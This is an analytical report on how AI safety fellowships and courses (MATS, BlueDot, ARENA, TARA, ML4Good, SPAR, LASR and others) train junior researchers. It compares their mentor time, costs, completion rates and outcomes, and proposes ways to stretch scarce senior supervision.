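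A program can attract many mentor applicants without finding many good mentors. MATS accepted only 38 of the 87 applicants in its winter 2024–25 round. It asked 12 advisers from labs, nonprofits, think tanks and grantmakers to rate applicants from 1 to 10, and generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, plus some between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research areas. It accepted 11 of 18 applicants in oversight and control but only 7 of 24 in interpretability.

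The other 49 may still have been good mentors. MATS set its cut-offs partly to arrive at 80 fellows, so it would have set them lower with a larger budget. The advisers were also judging research directions, and someone working on an unfashionable topic may still teach research well. However, some accepted mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS turned to its waiting list and gave other mentors more places but still ended up with only 77 fellows, so the mentors it rated most highly did not have much spare time.

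More money could have paid for many of the unmet requests. In 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $19,200 stipend and up to $24,000 for computing. At those rates, the 143 places that mentors wanted but MATS had not planned for would cost between $2.7 million and $6.2 million, depending on how much computing the fellows used, plus housing, travel and staff. That is a lot for one programme, but a large funder could afford it, so places and money probably limit fellowships more than a lack of willing mentors does.

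That is compatible with what employers told MATS, because mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than hiring one. A mentor who spends about an hour a week can get 12 weeks of full-time research help, while MATS pays the stipend, provides the office and supplies research managers who help support the fellow. An employer has to pay and supervise a new hire for years. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers say they have the money and a clear need but can't find people who meet their standard. In his view, the main question for a fast-growing organisation is whether a new person is good enough to justify the extra management. So fellowships may have plenty of willing mentors even while organisations lack people to supervise new hires.

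A funder could test whether organisations are short of money or supervision by offering to pay the full cost of one extra junior for two years at each of 20 organisations. Those that accepted and hired someone would mainly have been short of money. The funder could then offer the rest a junior plus the salary of a part-time supervisor. Any that accepted only this second offer would have been short of supervision. Those that refused both would have to explain whether the obstacle was headcount rules, office space or the quality of the candidates.

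## Building courses and exercises that need little senior time

Courses and exercises save the most senior time when they teach skills that learners can practise and check for themselves. For example, a beginner can write code to train a small neural network, then run it to see whether it works. But someone who chooses a bad research question may not find out for months, and will often need an experienced researcher to explain what was wrong.

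### What people can learn from written material

Four skills suit written material well:

- Machine learning engineering, which means building, training and debugging models. Learners can check their code with automatic tests.
- The main arguments about why advanced AI might be dangerous. Learners can write an answer to a question and compare it with a model answer.
- Standard methods, such as training a probe, a simple classifier that picks out what a model represents internally. Learners can repeat a published experiment and see whether they get the same result.
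- Reading papers. Learners can read how an experiment worked, predict the result and then look it up.

Research taste is much harder to teach this way. Sam Dower of BlueDot Impact tells people on its 30-hour project course to focus on taste and leave the coding to AI, because taste develops only through many rounds of experiments. A senior researcher could help a little by publishing a list of possible projects, asking readers to rank them, and then giving their own ranking with reasons. This would let readers practice judging other people's ideas, but researchers also have to come up with ideas themselves and decide when to abandon them.

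Participants in ARENA's coding bootcamp ran into this limit in May and June 2026, during a week on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. According to ARENA, participants often felt these exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on track, and some wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak. Yet they finished the course more confident in evaluations (7.3 out of 10) than in interpretability (6.4) or reinforcement learning (6.0). Evaluations may be easier to learn, but people may also feel more competent when they have fewer ways to discover their mistakes.

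A course should begin with complete worked solutions, leave out more steps as learners improve, and end with problems that have no instructions. In the 1980s, John Sweller and Graham Cooper had some algebra students study worked solutions while others solved the same problems themselves. Those who studied the solutions learned faster and did better on similar problems, but had no clear advantage on problems with a different structure. Later experiments found that worked solutions help beginners most and can slow down people who already know the material.

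### The main resources

BlueDot and ARENA are the best-known providers, and other groups have built on their work or written their own:

- The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs AI Safety, Ethics and Society, an online course based on a textbook by its director, Dan Hendrycks. Groups meet by video for 90 minutes a week, and participants then have four weeks for a project.
- The AI Safety Atlas is a free online textbook of nine chapters from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* lists about 150 university students a year and more than 550 people in training programmes who use it.
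- ML4Good runs residential bootcamps of about eight days in several countries. It adapted part of its technical material from ARENA and added more on governance and career choices.
- TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, taught ARENA's exercises on Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025, for people who couldn't leave a job or family to attend a full-time course.
- Neel Nanda's guide to interpretability is for people working alone. Nanda advises them to spend no more than about a month on the basics before trying small research projects that last a few days.

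These resources overlap heavily, which is mostly good. ML4Good and TARA could start quickly because others had already written and tested the exercises.

### How BlueDot's technical course works

In the first week of the part-time version, participants study why it is hard to make AI safe. They spend two or three hours reading and writing answers to exercises, then join their group for a two-hour video call. The course's six units cover training methods, tests for dangerous behaviour, interpretability and ways to limit harm. In the third unit, participants choose one of four companies and study how it tests its models. In the last unit, they write a one-page plan for their contribution.

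The facilitator leads the call and answers questions. In August 2026, Chris Strahle, who has led groups on BlueDot's biosecurity course, described for BlueDot Impact how he runs his calls. Two days before each one, he reminds participants to prepare and asks them to choose different parts of the exercise, so that they have something to teach each other. In a shared document, they write what they learned and what they still don't understand. On the call, they read and comment on each other's notes, then work in small groups while Strahle moves between them.

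Strahle writes his own answers beforehand because he finds it easier to challenge other people's answers when he can compare them with his own. BlueDot advertises no exam, so the facilitator and the other participants do most of the checking. Group checking works well for arguments, where the aim is to notice a weak step, but a confident group could agree on something false if the facilitator didn't know the subject.

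Strahle used to let unprepared people listen silently. He found that they disrupted the session and often came unprepared again, so he now asks them to reschedule.

### How ARENA works

ARENA spends its first week on the basics of neural networks and PyTorch, a standard programming library for machine learning. The week is optional, but all but two participants on the latest course took it. Participants hear a lecture in the morning, then work through exercises in pairs. One described spending a day building GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch.

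The exercises come with automatic tests and written solutions, so a pair can often find its own mistakes. Participants who get stuck message a teaching assistant on Slack. At the end of each day they fill in a two-minute form about how the pairing went, and ARENA's software uses the answers to choose future partners. They spend the last week on a project of their own.

The teaching assistants don't have to be senior researchers, though some are very experienced. Senior people contribute mainly by giving evening talks. The latest course had nine talks, and if each took two hours, including preparation, they required less than an hour of senior time per participant.

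Both courses save senior researchers' time by having other people answer routine questions. But ARENA is harder to expand than a discussion course because it needs teaching assistants who can debug code and explain the mathematics.

### Enrolment, completion and cost

TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that the course cost A$18,880 for 21 people, or about A$899 each. Each additional participant would have cost about A$382 until TARA needed a second teaching assistant. The venues were free and volunteers did much of the organising, so TARA expects later rounds to cost more.

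ML4Good's Carolina Oliveira told Gaspar that an average bootcamp cost about €30,000 for 20 people. The cheapest cost €22,000, and one with 26 people cost about €40,000. Salaries for teachers and assistants were the largest expense. Oliveira didn't say whether the average included ML4Good's two full-time staff, who organise 12 bootcamps a year.

| Provider | Learners | Finished | Cost per learner | Later outcomes |
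|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 27 | 26 | no figure | 6 had safety jobs lined up, all before the course |
| TARA, 2025 | 21 | 19 | A$899 | 3 part-time safety jobs, 1 research programme |
| ML4Good | about 20 per bootcamp | no figure | about €1,500 | no figure |
| BlueDot Impact | over 10,000 by 2026 | no recent figure | no figure | about 1,000 of the first 5,000 in "high-impact jobs" |
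| AI Safety Atlas | over 1,000 students | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The Atlas also projects 7,300 independent readers a year, but it doesn't say how many chapters they read.

BlueDot Impact's newest completion figures are two years old. Its *AI Alignment June 2024 retro* reported that 67 per cent of participants attended the eighth session and 50 per cent completed a project. BlueDot has since replaced that course with a much shorter one, so its current completion rate could be quite different. It has raised $71 million and given away $12.6 million in grants. Dividing the rest by 10,000 learners puts the cost per learner at no more than about $5,800, and the true figure must be far lower because much of that money is for future growth.

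The outcomes are harder to interpret than the costs. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* (2025), the source of the figure of 1,000 graduates, does not define a high-impact job or count the people who already had one when they enrolled. At ARENA, all six people with jobs lined up had secured them before the course began. Two others were in hiring processes that resulted from their being at ARENA, which is better evidence that the course helped. A later survey could show how many of the rest found work and whether they would have found it without the course.

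ARENA measures learning by asking participants to rate themselves. Their average confidence in building one kind of reinforcement learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9 out of 10. A change this large probably reflects real learning, but people tend to rate themselves generously after five weeks of hard work. Applicants already take a coding test, so ARENA could give a similar test at the end and compare the scores.

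Evidence on outcomes is often weak for this kind of training. Miltner, Kadar-Satat and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's coding?* that it is unclear whether British coding and data science bootcamps deliver the jobs and salaries they promise, even though the government has invested heavily in them.

### Choosing between self-study and a group

Self-study is cheap and open to everyone. BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of applicants to its course on AI strategy and about 75 per cent of applicants to its governance course, but anyone can read the material for free. Self-paced courses can cost very little per person once they have a large audience. HealthLearn, which trains nurses and midwives online, reported in its *2025 Wrap-Up* (2026) that its philanthropic cost per completed course fell from $14 to about $2 in a year. It spread its costs over nearly 55,000 completions, a number few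 AI safety courses will ever reach.

Most people who start studying on their own don't finish. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found in *The MOOC Pivot* (2019) that about 3 per cent of people who joined online courses from Harvard and MIT in 2017–18 completed them. Many had only wanted to look around, but among those who had paid for a certificate, just under half finished.

Ninety per cent of TARA's participants completed the course, though on average they thought they would have had only a 42 per cent chance of finishing ARENA's material alone. They also had a financial reason to finish, since each had paid a A$150 deposit and TARA returned A$165 to those who attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. TARA had also selected them from 46 applicants. The 42 per cent is a guess by people who enjoyed the course, but even if it is somewhat too low, meeting every week seems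 to have made a large difference.

Groups may also help people learn faster. ARENA's participants estimated that four weeks of material would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn on their own. By their estimates, a taught week saved the most time on reinforcement learning, where it replaced 3.3 weeks of self-study, and the least on evaluations, where it replaced 1.3. An organiser with few teaching assistants could therefore use them for reinforcement learning and let people study evaluations on their own, with an expert to review what they build. One participant thought speed mattered less than having the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

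For most beginners, a small group with a fixed weekly meeting is worth the extra resources. People who have already taught themselves a technical subject may do just as well with the written material and someone to ask when they get stuck.

### Choosing facilitators

The Center for AI Safety asks facilitators for about five hours a week over 12 weeks. With eight people in a group, that is about 7.5 facilitator hours per learner. If senior researchers led the groups, each learner would use more than half as much senior time as a fellow who gets an hour of mentoring a week. People who have recently taken the course are therefore a much better choice as facilitators, provided they can pass difficult questions to an expert.

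Volunteers keep costs down, and they learn the material better by explaining it. Organisers can more easily hold paid facilitators to a standard, and can ask them to prepare properly and return for the next round. BlueDot Impact used to train new facilitators for four hours a week in the two weeks before a course began. It now makes its training materials available to anyone. BlueDot's *Running versions of our courses* (2026) also allows local groups to reuse the readings, exercises, sample answers and session plans without asking permission.

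ML4Good pays its teachers and has a sensible way of training future lead teachers, who first co-teach with an experienced one. Oliveira thought two experienced assistants could look after 20 people, but two new ones would struggle. An organiser who wants to double the number of bootcamps will therefore need to start training teachers well before finding venues.

A reasonable compromise is to pay people whose absence would ruin a session, such as lead teachers and coding assistants, and to use volunteers for discussion groups, which can easily merge if a volunteer drops out.

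### Choosing what to write and who should write it

A shared curriculum takes less writing time per learner. It also lets organisers in different cities compare results, because their learners do the same exercises. But it can't cover every research area well. ARENA's participants asked for more on AI control, testing models by trying to make them misbehave, and ways to supervise models more capable than their users. One wondered whether the course still spent too much time on interpretability.

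BlueDot decided in 2025 to hire a specialist to design and run each of its main courses. This keeps an expert responsible for the content, but BlueDot has to replace each specialist who leaves. One of its former technical specialists now works at Anthropic. Most organisations can't afford several specialists. They would do better to share a core course on engineering and the main arguments, then add modules of a few days for particular research areas.

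Senior researchers are the best people to decide what those modules should contain, because they know which methods people still use and which published results have failed to hold up. But they may misjudge difficulty because they no longer remember what confused them. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, wrote a new chapter with five sets of exercises for the latest course. Participants liked it, but some sets took longer than the day ARENA had allowed.

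A recent learner who drafts the exercises will usually notice this sort of problem sooner. A senior researcher can then check the draft for errors and outdated methods, and a few beginners can try it before the course starts. This would take much less senior time than having the researcher write everything. The draft does need a good editor, because someone who learned a method last month may misunderstand it in ways that look convincing.

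### Working out the senior time per learner

An organiser can estimate the senior time used by written material with a simple formula:

senior hours per learner = (W / Y + U) / N

W is the senior hours needed to write the course, Y the years before it needs a complete rewrite, U the senior hours spent on updates each year, and N the number of people who finish each year.

Suppose a senior researcher writes 25 days of exercises, spending 40 hours on each day's material, or 1,000 hours in total. The course is used for three years, with 300 hours of updates a year, and 80 people finish it each year, about as many as in three ARENA rounds. The senior time per learner is then (1,000 / 3 + 300) / 80, or about 7.9 hours. The writing and updating times are guesses, so an organiser should replace them with real records.

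| Case | Senior hours per learner |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 7.9 |
| Other programmes reuse the course, so 480 people finish each year | 1.3 |
| A recent learner does 80% of the writing and updating | 1.6 |
| Half as many people finish | 15.8 |
| The course needs a complete rewrite every year, with no other updates | 12.5 |

In the starting case, the course uses about two-thirds as much senior time per learner as a 12-week fellowship with an hour of mentoring a week. If the author has to rewrite everything each year, it uses slightly more. Written material saves a lot of senior time only if it has many learners or if people who aren't senior do most of the work. This is a strong argument for reusing existing courses and a weaker one for asking every research team to write its own.

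The formula leaves out the time of facilitators and teaching assistants. Organisers should count that separately, because a programme can use little senior time and still be expensive.

### How courses go wrong

Outdated material is the most predictable problem. After its January 2026 course, ARENA warned that leading methods in AI safety can become obsolete within months. It had just finished its largest expansion of material yet and hoped to hire a full-time content developer. BlueDot decided its courses were no longer comprehensive enough after OpenAI announced o3, a model with much stronger reasoning, in December 2024. It interviewed more than 50 experts before redesigning them. At an hour each, the interviews would have taken about 50 hours of expert time, which is very little per learner because BlueDot trains thousands of people.

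Frequent small updates can prevent some of these large revisions. In *Template Session Plans* (2024), BlueDot asked facilitators to wait until just before each session to copy that week's activities, because its staff often improved them during the course. Organisers can also ask a few working researchers each year which exercises they would remove. Learners may not notice that a method is obsolete, so good satisfaction scores don't show that a course is current.

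High dropout is easier to see, but organisers need to record it at each stage. At BlueDot, attendance at the eighth session fell from 71 to 67 per cent between two courses in 2024, perhaps because staff added a week. Over the same period, the share of participants who completed a project rose from 36 to 50 per cent. Organisers who looked only at attendance would have thought the course was getting worse.

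Confusing instructions can drive people away too. BlueDot used to set an introduction to machine learning in the same week as a social meeting for new groups. According to BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024), participants mixed the two up, so staff removed the introduction. BlueDot now offers a separate two-hour course for people who lack the background. Lower dropout after a change like this is good news, but lower dropout after a provider starts rejecting more applicants may only mean that it admitted people who would have finished anyway.

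The most serious failure, and a harder one to detect, is that people finish every exercise but still can't start a project. TARA's organisers thought ready-made project proposals might have improved the results of its three-week project phase, and regretted giving participants so little help with their next steps. BlueDot offers a separate project course with weekly mentoring. It typically gives participants $50 to $100 for first experiments, and up to $500 once they have promising results. This gives beginners a cheap way to learn from a failed idea, though 30 hours is rarely enough for more than one or two attempts.

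Ready-made proposals help people complete a first project, but they can hide this failure because someone else has chosen the question. A provider could check by giving graduates a broad topic and two days to choose a question, run one experiment and explain what they would do next. A researcher who doesn't know who took the course could then compare their work with that of similar applicants who didn't get a place. If the graduates wrote better code but chose no better questions, more exercises probably wouldn't help them, and the provider should spend its remaining senior time on project feedback.

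## Running mentored research programmes with fewer mentor hours

The main thing a fellowship adds to a course is feedback on a real research project. Each week, a newcomer who can already write the code runs an experiment, shows the result to an experienced researcher, and learns what was wrong with it or what to try next. In 12 weeks they get about a dozen rounds of correction. Organisers who want to train more people have to keep this feedback useful while taking less of each mentor's time.

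### From application to extension at MATS

Applicants to MATS first fill in a general form, which takes most people one or two hours, according to MATS (2026). Those who do well apply to particular mentors, who test or interview some of them. Referees answer MATS's questions on a form instead of writing a letter. Mentors and applicants rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer.

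Selecting fellows also takes mentor time. In summer 2026, about four people reached a work test or interview for every offer. If a mentor spent half an hour on each, that would be two hours per fellow, a sixth of the 12 hours of meetings that MATS promises.

The new fellow then needs a project. In MATS's autumn 2026 round, some mentors assigned one, some offered a short list, and one gave fellows wide freedom to choose their own. The mentors from Anthropic start with a session where they pitch projects and fellows can pitch theirs. Fellows then spend about a week testing which ideas are feasible before they state their preferences. From the second week, each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions, and some also have co-mentors.

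Many fellows get more than the promised minimum of one hour a week with their mentor. In a survey of its winter 2023–24 round, MATS found that the median mentor spent 2 hours a week communicating with each fellow, and the average was 3. At 2 hours a week, a 12-week fellowship takes 24 mentor hours per fellow. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and with whatever is holding the project up.

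Fellows write a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. The plan requires them to explain why the project matters, but its grade is a weak indicator of their research ability. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an analysis of MATS data, compared the grades with mentors' ratings in three successive rounds. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The grades also had almost no correlation with later publications. These weak correlations are a concern because MATS uses blind reviews of fellows' milestones, along with mentors' endorsements, to decide who can stay on.

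MATS accepts about 80 per cent of fellows who apply for the 6- or 12-month extension, and about 75 per cent of all fellows continue, which implies that nearly all of them apply. Extensions account for about 60 per cent of the time fellows spend in the programme. The main phase lasts 10 or 12 weeks, which is short for research. Fellows who took the 2024 extension told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum in the main phase and were far from publishable results. A mentor who stays involved will have watched the fellow work for 9 to 15 months, long enough to write a reference employers can rely on.

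### How other programmes compare

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) puts people into teams of three or four, and each team writes a paper under one supervisor. AI Safety Camp runs online, and its project leads propose projects and guide their own teams. Astra, which Larkin lists as a full-time fellowship, is for people who want to move into safety work or found an organisation. The Anthropic Fellows Program began with six months of funded research for 10 to 15 people, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, and a later round took 32.

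| Programme | Length | Support | Mentor time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, full-time | $19,200, plus housing, travel, meals and computing | At least 12 hours per fellow | Research plan and presentation |
| SPAR | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Unpaid; up to $30,000 per project for research costs | About 26–130 hours per project | Demo day |
| LASR Labs, early 2027 | 13 weeks, full-time | £15,000, plus food, office and flights | One supervisor per team; no figure for hours | Paper |
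| AI Safety Camp, early 2026 | 3 months, 10 hours a week | Stipends only if funds allow | Weekly team meetings | Presentation |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks, full-time | £6,000–8,000, plus travel, meals, computing and help with housing | About 9 hours per fellow, if meetings last an hour | Research project |
| Astra | 5 months, full-time | $42,000, plus computing | No figure | Research or a new organisation |
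| Anthropic Fellows Program | 6 months at launch, full-time | Funded; no current figure | No figure | Research project |
| PhD | 4–6 years | University stipend | About 190 hours over four years, at an hour a week | Thesis |

The stipend is often less than half the cost of a fellow. At MATS, the stipend and the maximum computing budget total $43,200 per fellow, before housing, food and staff. AI Safety Camp is far cheaper. Its budget for the early 2026 round allowed $70,000 for 35 projects without stipends, or $300,000 for 40 projects with them. AI Safety Camp said in its appeal that the larger sum would have supported more than 150 people, which is less than $2,000 each. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* set a goal of $90,000 for the next round. But participants who work ten hours a week for three months get only about 130 hours of research practice, compared with 480 at MATS.

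LASR and MATS may need similar amounts of junior labour for each paper. A LASR team puts 36 to 48 person-weeks into a paper after its first week, and a MATS fellow who takes a six-month extension works for about 38 weeks. MATS counts more than 160 papers by over 500 researchers since late 2021, or about one for every three people, and LASR's rate is about the same if every LASR team finishes its paper. The comparison is rough because MATS fellows often write with people outside the programme, and recent fellows have had little time to publish. A LASR team finishes in three months, so newcomers who need a paper to get a job may do better at LASR.

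A doctorate provides much more supervision for the money than MATS does. If the stipend were $40,000 a year, four years would cost $160,000 before tuition, or about $840 per hour of supervision. MATS costs $3,600 per hour if fellows get one hour of supervision a week, or $1,800 if they get two. Universities already pay for many doctorates, so a funder might pay nothing. But someone who starts a four-year doctorate in 2027 won't finish until 2031, which is too late for funders who expect the most important safety work to happen before then.

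Funding can replace some mentor time for researchers who are already fairly independent. The MATS Residency, which Larkin also lists, pays up to 30 researchers a year between $155,000 and $285,000 to pursue their own agendas for 6 to 24 months, with advisers. Such funding can't do much for beginners, who need frequent correction more than the freedom to set their own agenda.

### What research managers save

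MATS first tried its current form of research management in autumn 2023, with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. A research manager met each fellow weekly to ask about progress, obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, then sent him a short report. Perez said these reports provided "almost all of the value" of his own one-to-one check-ins.

Other mentors gained much less. In the next round's survey, the median mentor credited research managers with 4 extra productive hours over the whole programme and about 10 per cent more work. The median fellow reported 10 extra hours. These are self-reported estimates from 2024, but there seem to be no better ones.

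Four hours over a ten-week round is only 24 minutes a week. At 2 hours a week per fellow, a typical mentor didn't save enough time to take on another. Perez may have gained more because he had several fellows' projects to keep track of. If so, programmes should assign research managers first to the mentors with the most fellows.

In the same survey, the median mentor valued the service at $3,000 and the median fellow at $1,000. With about three fellows per mentor, the combined value is roughly $2,000 per fellow. If a research manager costs $150,000 a year and looks after 15 fellows at a time, a 12-week round would cost about $2,300 per fellow. On these guesses, the service is worth nearly as much as it costs.

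Much of the research managers' work helped fellows without saving mentors any time. One fellow got help setting up cloud computing, another realised that they were almost constantly short of sleep, and several wanted someone they could safely talk to about their doubts. A research manager can also notice that a project has been stuck for two weeks. But a manager who isn't an expert may not notice that an experiment is measuring the wrong thing, so the mentor still has to look at the results.

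### Putting several juniors on one project

A mentor with four fellows on four projects has to remember four sets of results and hold four meetings. If the fellows share a project, one meeting can serve them all, and they can answer many of each other's questions. Some of the Anthropic projects at MATS have daily meetings that the mentors don't attend.

LASR's record suggests that teams of newcomers can do good research under one supervisor. Its recent papers include three at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025. This doesn't show that each member learned as much as they would have working alone, and nobody seems to have directly compared team and individual projects.

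Teams have drawbacks that you can't see in a list of papers. One person may make most of the decisions while another only runs the code. A paper usually has one first author, or a few who share the credit, so it is weaker evidence about each member. The supervisor also sees less of each person's work, which makes the supervisor's reference less useful to an employer. A supervisor could reduce these problems by giving each member a separate question within the project and having them present their own results.

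### How many fellows a mentor can supervise

Take a mentor who can spare four hours a week. Suppose each project takes 1.5 hours, for a meeting and for reading results, and each fellow takes another half-hour for individual questions and feedback:

mentor hours per week = 1.5 × projects + 0.5 × fellows

Two fellows with a project each use all four of the mentor's hours, or 2 hours per fellow, which is the median in MATS's survey. Suppose a very good research manager handles planning, progress reports and practical problems, and this cuts the mentor's time to 1.25 hours per project plus 0.25 hours per fellow.

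| Arrangement | Fellows | Mentor hours per week | Hours per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor alone, a project each | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Research manager, a project each | 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Mentor alone, one team project | 4 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Research manager, two team projects | 6 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

When two fellows work on separate projects, a research manager saves the mentor an hour, which is not enough to take on a third fellow, who would need an hour and a half. If fellows share a project, the mentor can supervise twice as many, even without a research manager. With a research manager and shared projects, the mentor can supervise two teams of three.

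Six fellows per mentor is optimistic. Without a research manager, two teams of three would take six hours a week, so the example assumes that the manager saves the mentor two of those hours. The median mentor in MATS's survey gained only 24 minutes. With a saving that small, the mentor could supervise one team of four or five but not two teams. An organiser should plan for about four fellows per mentor and ask mentors to record their hours before adding more fellows.

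The example also assumes the mentor's four hours are fixed. In the same survey, 95 per cent of mentors said time spent on an additional fellow would have come out of their own projects. If programmes fill every spare hour with more fellows, mentors may not come back for another round.

### Using recent graduates as first-line mentors

Recent fellowship graduates can answer many of the questions that would otherwise go to a senior researcher. SPAR already relies on them, typically accepting mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow and asking them for 2 to 10 hours a week. Junior mentors must propose projects close to their existing research, which is sensible because they can't yet judge much outside it. SPAR also requires regular written reports from participants, so its staff can see when a project has stalled.

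Another arrangement is to add a junior mentor alongside the senior one. In his MATS profile, Arthur Conmy offers to pair new fellows with others, including people in their extension. He finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to work quickly. Someone who has just learned to run experiments quickly may be good at teaching it, which would leave Conmy to decide what the team should try next. A biosecurity mentor expects a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student in his group to give fellows feedback about once a week.

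Recent graduates could provide a substantial share of the hours new fellows need. If 75 per cent of a round of 120 fellows continue, about 90 are in an extension when the next round begins. If a third of them each gave two hours a week to newcomers, they would provide 60 hours, half of the 120 hours a week needed to give every new fellow the minimum.

Mentoring takes junior researchers away from their own research when they most need a publication. Programmes could pay them for the time and count good mentoring in their favour when they apply for senior jobs. Junior mentors may also pass on mistakes. They may not know that a standard method is unreliable, for example, so the senior researcher should still approve the design of the main experiment. No one appears to have measured whether newcomers learn less from junior mentors.

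### Specifying projects and sharing code

A beginner can easily spend a month on a question that an expert would have rejected in five minutes. Pivotal used to choose fellows first and find mentors later. Partly to avoid this problem, it switched to having people apply to particular mentors, so that projects would be well scoped from the start (Pivotal, 2025). The 2026 round kept weekly one-to-one meetings with the mentor and added a weekly session with a research manager, according to Pivotal. The reasoning is convincing, but Pivotal hasn't published a comparison of projects before and after the change.

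Mentors can waste time by writing projects in advance, because some projects attract few applicants. In autumn 2025, SPAR's most popular project received 249 applications and its least popular received five. A mentor who spends five hours on a proposal has spent little more than an hour per person if they take four people, but has wasted all five hours if nobody suitable applies.

A fellow who receives a ready-made project also gets less practice in choosing questions, the skill employers find hardest to obtain. As a compromise, LASR has participants spend the first week criticising several proposed projects before they say which they prefer. The Anthropic mentors' trial week is similar. Both make fellows find reasons to reject a question, though they give little practice in inventing one. Mentors could go further by specifying only the first month and asking fellows to propose the next experiment.

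Shared code saves mentors time because they don't have to help every fellow build the same tools. The Anthropic mentors at MATS generally share their infrastructure. The employers MATS interviewed in 2025 also wanted fellows to work in large shared codebases, where they would have to understand other people's code and submit changes for review. Peers could do much of that review. But someone has to maintain the code, and a mistake in a shared tool can spoil several projects.

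Good access to computing helps for a similar reason, since a fellow waiting for results has nothing to show the mentor, but it is expensive. *The serious people are in War Mode*, an account by a MATS fellow, puts the budget at $1,000 per fellow per week, rising to $2,000 for the next round. The fellow and a teammate asked for another $3,000. Before the programme, the fellow had expected to pay for experiments out of a salary, but came to think this was unrealistic for serious work. The $2,000 weekly budget is more than MATS pays a fellow per week.

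### Short trials and longer observation

Some of the employers MATS interviewed wanted to observe juniors for longer than a fellowship allows, while others wanted four-week trials that would screen four to five times as many people. Both options draw on the same supervision time. A programme that can supervise 96 person-weeks could take eight people for 12 weeks, 24 for four weeks or four for 24 weeks. Four-week trials would therefore only triple the number of candidates, and screening four or five times as many would require less supervision per person each week. A month may be enough to see whether someone works quickly and communicates well, but it is unlikely to show what they do when a promising project fails after ten weeks, which is a better test of independence.

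A programme can combine the two by starting with a trial and keeping some of the participants. Twelve people could do four weeks each, and the best four could continue for another 12. This also takes 96 supervised weeks, but mentors see 12 people instead of eight, and four of them for 16 weeks. However, eight people have to leave after a month. People with permanent jobs or families could rarely take that risk, so the trial should be paid and, if possible, remote.

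Neel Nanda used a trial like this in winter 2023–24. He accepted 30 people into a remote training phase of about a month, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Ten went on to the main programme, mostly based on their sprint. Twenty-four trainees received about $4,800 each, so the stipends cost roughly $11,500 per person selected. That seems expensive for a selection test, but the trainees also learned interpretability, and the successful pairs continued their sprint projects. Another 15 people took part without a stipend because MATS was short of money.

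Shorter tests are much less work. Pivotal sets a mentor-specific task of one to three hours, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026). It is less clear what such tests measure. In its 2026 data, MATS found almost no correlation between applicants' overall scores and their results on one take-home test. Only strong applicants took the test, which makes a correlation harder to detect, but the test results may also be mostly noise. A programme could find out by keeping the scores and comparing them with how fellows later perform.

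### Making mentors' references more useful

Employers also asked for every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. They learn little from ordinary academic references because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". An evaluation would take a mentor perhaps an hour per fellow and could save several employers from running their own trials.

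A form with separate scores may add little information beyond a single score, however, because one overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in MATS mentors' scores. The scores can also be generous. In winter 2023–24, mentors gave an average of 8.1 out of 10 when asked whether their fellows should receive support to continue their research.

The evaluation form would work better if it asked mentors where the fellow ranks among everyone they have supervised, and had them describe a decision the fellow made without help and what happened next. The research manager, who also sees the fellow every week, could independently fill in the parts on planning and communication. Mentors will probably be more candid if the evaluation goes only to employers, but fellows could not then correct mistakes in it.

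### Whether mentors decide which topics juniors learn

When fellowships specify projects, they save mentors time and give them more influence over what juniors study. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled them by research theme. Garg treats each project as a bet by the senior researchers behind it, and the collection as a picture of where the field is betting on its next researchers.

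A list of projects is a good way to see what seniors are willing to teach, but it doesn't show how many people take part, since a stream that takes eight fellows and a stream that takes one may each appear once. Large part-time programmes can also dominate a combined list. SPAR offered 137 projects in spring 2026, about five times the 27 at AI Safety Camp, as listed in Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*. Nor does a list show whether juniors would have preferred different topics.

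MATS's records suggest that mentors have a lot of influence over what fellows research. MATS chooses mentors first and then chooses fellows to suit them. In winter 2023–24, 52 per cent of fellows' presentations featured interpretability, and MATS decided to include less of it in its next rounds. The following winter, it accepted a much smaller share of mentor applicants in interpretability than in oversight and control. So the mix of research depends on which mentors the programme chooses as well as on who applies to mentor.

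Applicants seem fairly flexible. MATS found that applicants and their eventual mentors often find each other late, and that asking for early preferences was more trouble than it was worth for most people. SPAR says that well-known mentors and prestigious organisations usually attract the most applicants, which suggests that many people choose a mentor as much as a topic. A respected researcher who starts offering projects on a neglected topic could therefore attract good people to it fairly quickly.

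Using recent graduates as mentors would make the current mix of research topics harder to change. SPAR's rule that junior mentors stay close to their own research protects newcomers from bad supervision, but it also means that a field with many interpretability graduates will offer many interpretability projects the next year. A programme that wants more people to work on AI control, for example, should assign its senior mentors' hours to that topic first and leave the well-staffed topics to its graduates.

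## Using AI systems to train juniors while AI takes over junior work

Many questions that juniors ask their mentors, such as why a training run crashed or what an equation in a paper means, have known answers. AI models can answer most of these cheaply at any hour. But models can also do much of the routine coding that juniors used to learn from and that made them worth hiring. AI may therefore help each senior researcher train more juniors while reducing the number that employers need.

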